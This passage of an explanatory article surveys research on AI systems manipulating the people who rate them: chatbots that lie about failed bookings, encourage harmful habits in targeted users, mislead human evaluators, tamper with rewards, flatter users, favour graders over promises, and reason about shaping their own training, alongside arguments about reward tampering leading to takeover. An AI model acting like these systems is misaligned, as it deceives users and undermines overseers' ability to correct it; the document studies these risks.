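Fresh raters, people who have never used the assistant, can weaken the retraining loop. After the second retraining in the table above, 36 of the 100 users have changed and 61% of choices favour flattery. If the developer replaced half of the choices with those of fresh raters, the share would fall to 53%, which isn't enough to reverse the reward model's preference. That would require fresh raters to supply about 70% of the choices. The developer would also need to replace them regularly, since people who rate the assistant every week become users themselves. Fresh raters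 also can't help with a trick that works on everyone at first sight.

Manipulation can lower an agent's total reward if people complain or leave. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned with the site. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it because lost trust lowers its later reward. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With Bob, a longer horizon encourages manipulation, because he gives more reward after the change. Whether a longer horizon breaks the loop therefore depends on whether the person comes to resent the influence or enjoy it.

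Users can also respond by leaving. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people who adjust how much they consume when a platform recommends content far from their own opinions. The platform earned least from users who kept cutting back. When it periodically tried new recommendations, their opinions didn't drift in the long run. But this defence requires people to notice that something is wrong, and people whose preferences have been successfully changed no longer want to complain. Bob also can't protect himself by reporting, in advance, a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later rewards, because his influenced self could report larger rewards in return, and so on without end.

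Outside attempts to break a loop may strengthen it. The sleep reminders were meant to get people off the platform at night, but they gave the recommender new information about how to keep them there. Luo and colleagues recommend that platforms judge such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system, because a campaign aimed at users also supplies training data to the algorithm.

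## Have trained AI systems manipulated the people who rate them?

Chatbots have manipulated their raters in the sense that they have learned to lie to them and flatter them for better scores. The most detailed training experiments used simulated raters, but OpenAI and Meta have both seen milder versions with real users. In almost every case, the chatbot exploited a weakness that its raters already had, such as a liking for agreement or too little time to check an answer. The experiments so far haven't shown a language model learning to change people in a lasting way to get higher ratings from them.

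### Chatbots trained on simulated users

The chatbots that lied about failed bookings came from one of four settings that Williams and colleagues built to study training on user feedback:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and wants the chatbot's permission to carry on.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see this.
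- In action-advice, a user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, a user asks about a political issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

One language model wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages. Another read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.

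Each round of training began with 160 conversations per environment. The ten highest-rated conversations were treated as having received a thumbs-up, and the ten lowest-rated a thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the highest-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the lowest-rated ones less likely, and the next round used the updated chatbot. The procedure included no instructions on how to manipulate anyone, so the chatbot had to produce a manipulative reply by chance before training could reinforce it.

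This took only a few rounds, even though the chatbot had behaved well at the start in nearly every conversation outside action-advice. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit says she is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory and replace what she takes so nobody notices. In political-questions, the chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

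The action-advice set-up comes closest to changing the rater. A user who takes the harmful action has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the action's drawbacks, which made users more likely to take it. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. The influence also lasted only two turns, after which the chatbot moved on to a different simulated user.

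In all four settings, the raters were simulated, and the chatbot exploited weaknesses that the experimenters had given the raters. The results also don't test the argument that an agent with a long horizon would invest in changing people. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that the chatbots were not significantly more harmful than with horizons of one or two steps.

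### Targeting a susceptible minority

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of therapy-talk in which most users preferred honest advice and only a few, whom they call gameable, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

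A small calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating from 4 to 9 and lowers anyone else's from 8 to 2. If the chatbot encouraged everyone, its average rating would change by

0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 6 = −5.78

If it encouraged only the gameable users, the average would rise by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. A developer watching the average would hardly notice.

The training method also gives rare users disproportionate weight. A batch of 160 conversations includes about three with gameable users. If those users give extreme ratings, high for encouragement and low for refusal, all three conversations can be among the 20 that the algorithm learns from. Gameable users would then supply 15% of the training examples, although they are only 2% of the users.

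The chatbot identified gameable users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Because these descriptions could have hinted at whom to manipulate, Williams and colleagues also tried an arbitrary cue, in which gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster with this cue, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. In another version, half the users were gameable and both kinds began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others.

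### Checks and safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tested their harmful chatbots on two existing benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. The scores were often no worse than before training, and for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, they didn't change. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a chatbot can pass it and still harm the users it has learned to target.

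The first safeguard tested was further safety training, which mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safeguard was working.

The second safeguard was a veto by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The veto often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the chatbot could still learn to be consistently harmful from borderline conversations that the veto let through.

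In the booking-assistance task, the veto backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This tactic also let it avoid admitting an error, and would be harder for an outside judge to recognise as manipulation than a false claim about a ticket.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it often planned to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This suggests intent but doesn't establish it, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at its answer. The chatbot may have learned the behaviour first and produced the justification afterwards.

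### Are larger models safer?

A later experiment suggests that this depends on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

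Larger models were less exploitative in therapy-talk (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more exploitative in action-advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model played a therapist or a general assistant, and whether the prompt said the user was susceptible or left the model to infer it. In therapy-talk, the larger models also found safer ways to please gameable users, for example through tone or personal detail.

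The training method matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used an algorithm that compares five replies to the same message, so a model can learn a harmful reply only if it already writes such replies fairly often. Safety training makes them rare, which gives some protection. Williams and colleagues used KTO to train on the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations. In a sample that large, even an unlikely harmful reply can turn up and be reinforced.

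Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would become harmful. The exception was sycophancy, which predicted harm well in action-advice. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the trends with model size may not extend to the much larger models that companies now deploy.

### Did real people make more mistakes?

A simulated user may fall for tricks that a person would notice, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors of real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training with a reward model.

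In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

These people didn't supply the reward during training. In the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models: a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments, or a general one based on votes in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot in which people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The experiment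 therefore measured whether tricks that work on a substitute for human judgement also work on people.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
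| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, if at all. In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests but was easier to recognise as wrong.

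The evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds compared with 540, so the extra mistakes weren't due to carelessness. The same people judged both versions without knowing which was which, so as far as the experiment can show, the evaluators hadn't changed. The raters here were real people, and the models exploited their limited time.

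### A dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the training set-up produced much of this effect. Micah Carroll also co-led the study that used simulated users, so he is not sceptical about manipulation in general.

They inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained didn't receive enough of the story to work out the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't have recognised a right answer. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and persuasive writing became the main way to score.

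Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on several details of the set-up.

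The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions this choice. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts.

This criticism doesn't undermine the measurements of human error, since real people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The critics question whether a competent developer's training would produce such models. They accept the general risk, but they distinguish paid annotators from users, whose feedback they think has already caused the problem in deployed products. One reason for the difference, according to Williams and colleagues, is that a model usually has no information about the annotator who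 will judge it but may have a great deal about the user it is talking to.

### From flattery to altering the reward

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), language models occasionally rewrote their own reward functions. The experiment tested whether a model that learns to exploit its reward in easy ways, such as flattery, will go on to tamper with the reward itself. Some models did so without any training on that step, and standard safety training didn't prevent it, according to Eshuijs and colleagues.

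Unlike in the chatbot experiments, the model altered the process that computes its reward instead of manipulating people. The training tasks also used artificial rewards instead of live raters, and Wen and colleagues object that the experimenters designed those rewards to invite misbehaviour. The study shows that learned flattery and similar exploits can occasionally generalise to reward tampering, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on people's ratings would have this effect.

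MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic later ran an experiment using real production training tasks. Models that learned to exploit the rewards in those tasks also misbehaved in other situations, though more varied safety training helped. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up and published their code and trained models. Their experiments with one proposed remedy were inconclusive because misbehaviour was rare and the margins of error were wide.

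### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

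OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the sycophancy to the company's focus on short-term feedback, which neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail about the training.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. The memory feature also made it worse in some cases.

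OpenAI's automated tests gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people seemed to like the new one. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

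Users' approval thus influenced the outcome twice, first as part of the training reward and then as a reason for the release. If people rate flattery too highly, a test of which version they prefer will repeat the error. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't depend on those ratings.

The raters in this case were real people, and the model exploited their existing preference for agreement. OpenAI didn't report whether a few days of flattery changed anyone. It also didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, so the claim that the signal contributed relies on the company's own early assessment.

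OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which, like a longer horizon, helps only if people come to resent the flattery.

### Training for hearts at Meta

Meta has published figures for a similar kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict which would get one, then gave its score some weight in training alongside helpfulness and safety.

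They compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate at which users gave them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was one in a thousand, the larger increase would add about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

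When training gave too much weight to heart reactions, the chatbot began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so a warm goodbye attracts hearts whether or not the answer was good. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

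This is feedback gaming in a real product, and the chatbot exploited a habit its users already had. But not all of the 28% is gaming, since some people may simply have enjoyed a friendlier chatbot. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active a week or two later, but that correlation doesn't show that the hearts or the flattery kept them there.

More serious harm may have occurred elsewhere. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is concerning, but there are too few cases to establish that the training caused the behaviour.

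### How sycophantic are current models?

The answer varies greatly with the test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image.

Some studies have found high rates of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed their answers 46% of the time when simply asked "are you sure?" Lee's Korean-language article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues that tested 11 models on real requests for personal advice. People endorsed what the user had done in 39% of cases, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online forum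 stories in which most readers had blamed the writer.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), however, found little sycophancy on average in 8,830 responses from several generations of Google's Gemini models. Responses rated more sycophantic also tended to be rated less truthful. But the same AI judge gave both ratings at once, and 94% of the truthfulness ratings were the best possible, so the link may come partly from the judge.

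Flaws in the tests are part of the problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that one popular benchmark varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, so nobody can tell which changed the model's answer. Researchers also typically rely on an automated judge without checking whether people would call the same replies sycophantic.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from training on ratings. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Williams and colleagues caution that some of it may be present after pretraining, when a model learns to predict human text. A model that agrees too readily because of pretraining hasn't learned to manipulate a rater, even if raters reward it for agreeing.

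Broader tests of manipulation also give uneven results. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 simulated scenarios, including a negotiation, a debate and a sales conversation. A model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another (the average correlation was 0.055). The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales task. The models weren't learning from anyone's ratings, so the results show what current models will do under various pressures, but not how they came to do it.

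Attempts at manipulation can fail, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how well they work. In its experiments, people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model and then faced decisions with real stakes.

### Does an agreeable chatbot change the people who use it?

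The study in *Science* also included an experiment with 2,405 people. According to Lee, those who talked to a sycophantic AI even once became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

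This is the closest thing to the rater loop that anyone has measured with real people and a chatbot, because the flattery changed what people thought and also made them value the AI more. But a change after one conversation may not last. The sycophantic AI was following the experimenters' instructions and hadn't learned from ratings that flattery would be rewarded. As Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the comparison was with an AI instructed not to be sycophantic, so it can't show how people would have behaved without any AI.

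Conlon and Schwardmann included that missing comparison. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's first inclination than against it. But the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, when they should have moved further apart if the flattery had worked. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

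This is probably because people learned something from the AI's arguments and allowed for its bias. When the experimenters made the AI even more sycophantic, the two groups' choices converged less, but they didn't move further apart than the choices of people who had no AI. These were mostly economic decisions after a short chat, so the result doesn't rule out harm to someone who confides in a chatbot every night. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users that found high rates of sycophantic messages. The analysis covered only users who had been harmed, so it can't show how common such cases are.

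Companies have a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic if users prefer them that way. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed a validating chatbot more than a challenging one and were more willing to use it again, though those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the validating one.

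In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be true if people like some validation and today's chatbots already provide about as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. People who used AI at least once a week were, if anything, less easily swayed by it, which suggests some users learn to discount the flattery.

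## Would a more capable agent pursue its reward signal at all?

The argument that agents will change their raters assumes that an agent chooses the plan it expects to bring the most reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) defends a version of this premise for very capable agents. Marcus Hutter had already raised the possibility of manipulation in 2005. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against the premise, also in 2022.

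### The box and the camera

Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes can never tell for certain whether a reward is a message about the world or is itself the goal. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. The box is always right, so the example sets aside mistaken and dishonest raters. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

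Two models of the world explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the program receives only what the camera records. This refutes the distal model, so the agent's best plan is to control the camera's view, whatever happens to the world.

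The household assistant would have more models of its reward to choose from, because its reward passes through a person. The reward could depend on the state of the house, on what the owner believes about the house, on the score she enters, or on the number her app stores. The assistant could test whether her beliefs matter more than the house by hiding the laundry and waiting for the evening's score. It would deceive her if it concluded that its reward came from her beliefs, but if it traced the reward to the app's stored number, it could get reward without her.

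### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth more than the test costs. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce such agents, although he has designed one that breaks this assumption.
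3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly convinced of the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win. Here the opponents are people, who want some of the world's energy for growing food, while the agent wants all of it to protect its reward.

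A test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely. Suppose the assistant earns 0.7 a day for honest work and gives up one day's reward to test whether it can control the signal. If the proximal model is right, it then gets 1 a day, and if not, it goes back to 0.7. With a probability q for the proximal model, the test pays over 100 days if

99 × (0.7 + 0.3q) > 70

which means q above about 2.4%. Over 1,000 days, 0.23% is enough, while over five days q would have to be above 58%.

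Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. The idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that someone could interfere with, so the program would never test the second theory. But an agent that already has to model computers, cameras and people for its work can add the proximal model with little extra complexity. Cohen bases this on how complicated the two models seem, not on measurements of trained systems.

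The interviewers asked whether designers could cover the camera themselves during training and tell the agent to disregard those rewards. The designers would need some signal, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt the model that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. That model is slightly more complicated but still fits all the data. Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough such complications could make an agent dismiss the proximal model.

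The last two assumptions concern world takeover, which Cohen thinks the agent would need in order to secure its reward. He doubts that a weaker agent would tamper, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. The risk of being switched off is a good reason for a weak agent not to cover the camera, but it applies less to manipulating raters, because successful manipulation looks good to the rater.

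### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce one. Reward changes the agent's network so that the agent becomes more likely to act in certain ways in similar situations, and this process doesn't require the agent to care about reward.

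Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the AI does this, its network is mostly processing the trash, the can and its own movements, so training strengthens those computations. Turner asks why the AI would try to seize the button if it later learned that the button changes its network, since training has never strengthened any thought aimed at pressing it. If the work took place in a blue room, the AI could just as well have learned to care about blue walls.

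One argument that it would is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal and seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't mainly aim to do that.

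A capable agent that cares about putting trash away may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press it again instead of putting trash away. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the AI might still take control of the button to stop people from training it into something it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the trainer would lose control of the button in either case.

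Turner accepts several limits to his argument. In 2023 he added that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. He agrees that AIXI would pursue reward but doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he notes that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, because such reasoning helps with all of them. He had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The last two reservations now matter a great deal, because developers pretrain language models and then apply reinforcement learning across a broad range of tasks.

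### Can an agent find a new goal without watching the score?

In the interview, Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward" and asking which observations an agent treats as information about its goal. An agent that has to master unfamiliar video games must treat the score as such information, and it could interfere with its view of the score. A chatbot might treat the words "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success. It could then look for ways to make people say them, even without a concept of reward.

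Cohen and Turner disagree less about narrow systems than they seem to. Cohen thinks that saying a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same thing as saying it just wants to win. Unlike Turner, he thinks an agent acting in the wider world would need an enormous built-in bias to settle on the intended goal and never test the alternatives. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

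Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can learn only from real lives, and that sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate situations in which an old habit no longer earns reward, and correct the habit in advance. This is a good reply for such algorithms, but Turner's 2023 note excludes them. Turner's objection shows that agents don't automatically pursue reward, while Cohen's reply gives reasons to expect that agents will pursue it if they must work out new goals as they go.

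### The "Era of Experience" proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, want future agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Their preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes taking rewards from "grounded signals", which are measurable quantities such as profits, exam results or energy consumption. If a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network could combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps into a reward. She would also report how satisfied she was, and this feedback would be used to correct the network's mistakes.

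Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent could exploit every part of this reward. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to make her sleep longer, or force her to exercise. Her feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could also force her to give good feedback. Silver had said in a podcast that an agent that understood people's distress would change course before it paved the world with paperclips. Byrnes answers that such an agent might modify people so that they show less distress and more happiness. Hibbard conceded essentially this error in 2012.

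Silver and Sutton describe a two-level design, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below. Byrnes calls the description vague and offers his own reading, in which "good" and "bad" buttons select a reward function by setting the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He argues that a clever way of choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every available one leads a capable agent to do something dangerous. The objection is sound if that premise holds, but Byrnes supports the premise with examples rather than a proof.

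These examples assume that the agent maximises its reward, which Turner disputes. Byrnes also considers agents that don't. They judge a new plan with a learned estimate of its value, and the reward function corrects that estimate only after they have carried out the plan. People who avoid an addictive drug are following such an estimate, even though the drug would be rewarding if they took it. Some opioid addicts also take naltrexone, which Byrnes compares to editing their own reward function. An AI could likewise edit the reward function its designers gave it, and they might then be too late to correct it.

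Byrnes agrees with Turner that a trained agent may not pursue reward, but doesn't find this reassuring. He expects the kind of agents Silver and Sutton propose to be callous by default. He doesn't say this about today's language models. They take most of their behaviour from human text, so their apparent kindness is some evidence that they are actually kind. He expects that evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning contributes more to models' capabilities.

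### Models that grade themselves

The experiment in which Africa and Ting let small models set their own reward tests a very direct form of tampering. They first prove a simple result about it. Suppose a manipulative action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Choosing to manipulate on any one step then gains at least

1 − r

however little the agent values the future. With r = 0.7, the gain is at least 0.3. A short horizon is therefore no protection against manipulation that pays immediately.

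The experiment trained the models for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. The models exaggerated their grades much less when judging whether a film review was positive than when summarising news. For the reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20. Mistral-7B got about 75% of simple arithmetic questions right while exaggerating its grades, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together.

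Africa and Ting's result doesn't refute Turner's argument, although they used REINFORCE, one of the algorithms it covers. Writing a high grade always earned the models a high reward, so training strengthened that habit. The experiment didn't test whether the models would look for another way to raise their reward if they lost control of the grade. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might exaggerate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

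### Models that act on beliefs about their graders

Researchers can test whether reward matters to a model by changing what it believes earns reward and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

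They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that a grading program rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said that the program rewarded honesty and that the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

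| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into documents because a capable model might recognise a test if its instructions stated a grader's preference. They set the grader against another authority because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume users liked it too. They also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

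The same trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, late versions of o3 favoured the grader more than early versions did, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

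The evidence comes from coding tasks graded by a program, so it doesn't show that these models would manipulate a person. It also doesn't show that they meet Turner's definition, because a model might please its grader to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish that from pursuing approval for its own sake. Still, the late version's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward is only a weak, secondary concern.

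Turner's own reservation about broad training offers an explanation. Working out what the grader wants is useful in almost every training environment, whereas a habit such as putting trash away is useful in only a few. Serving the user applies just as broadly and earns as much reward when the user and the grader agree, but training favours satisfying the grader when they disagree.

Højmark and colleagues also review signs of reward-seeking in other companies' models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation was affecting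 what it did. But models can be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise an alignment test and still conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

### Reasoning about the next version of oneself

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported a related pattern in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, occasionally considered how training on its present actions would change later models. For instance, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training.

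OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* gives similar examples. In some, the model asks OpenAI to exclude its output from training or to give the attempt a negative reward. An agent that cared only about its immediate reward would have no reason to make either request.

The behaviour resembles Turner's trash-collecting AI, which leaves the button alone to keep its goals. But Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a model may start by working out what earns reward and later use that knowledge for something else. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well while people were rating it, so that training left those goals in place.

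### Manipulation without any concept of reward

Training can produce manipulation even if Turner is right about what agents pursue. Suppose the household assistant has only two replies after dusting, "All done" and "I couldn't reach the top shelf". The shelf is always out of reach, so "All done" is always false, but the owner never checks. She gives 0.9 for "All done" and 0.6 for the other reply. Under the training rule from the earlier flattery example, "All done" would rise from 10% of replies to 91% in 15 rounds.

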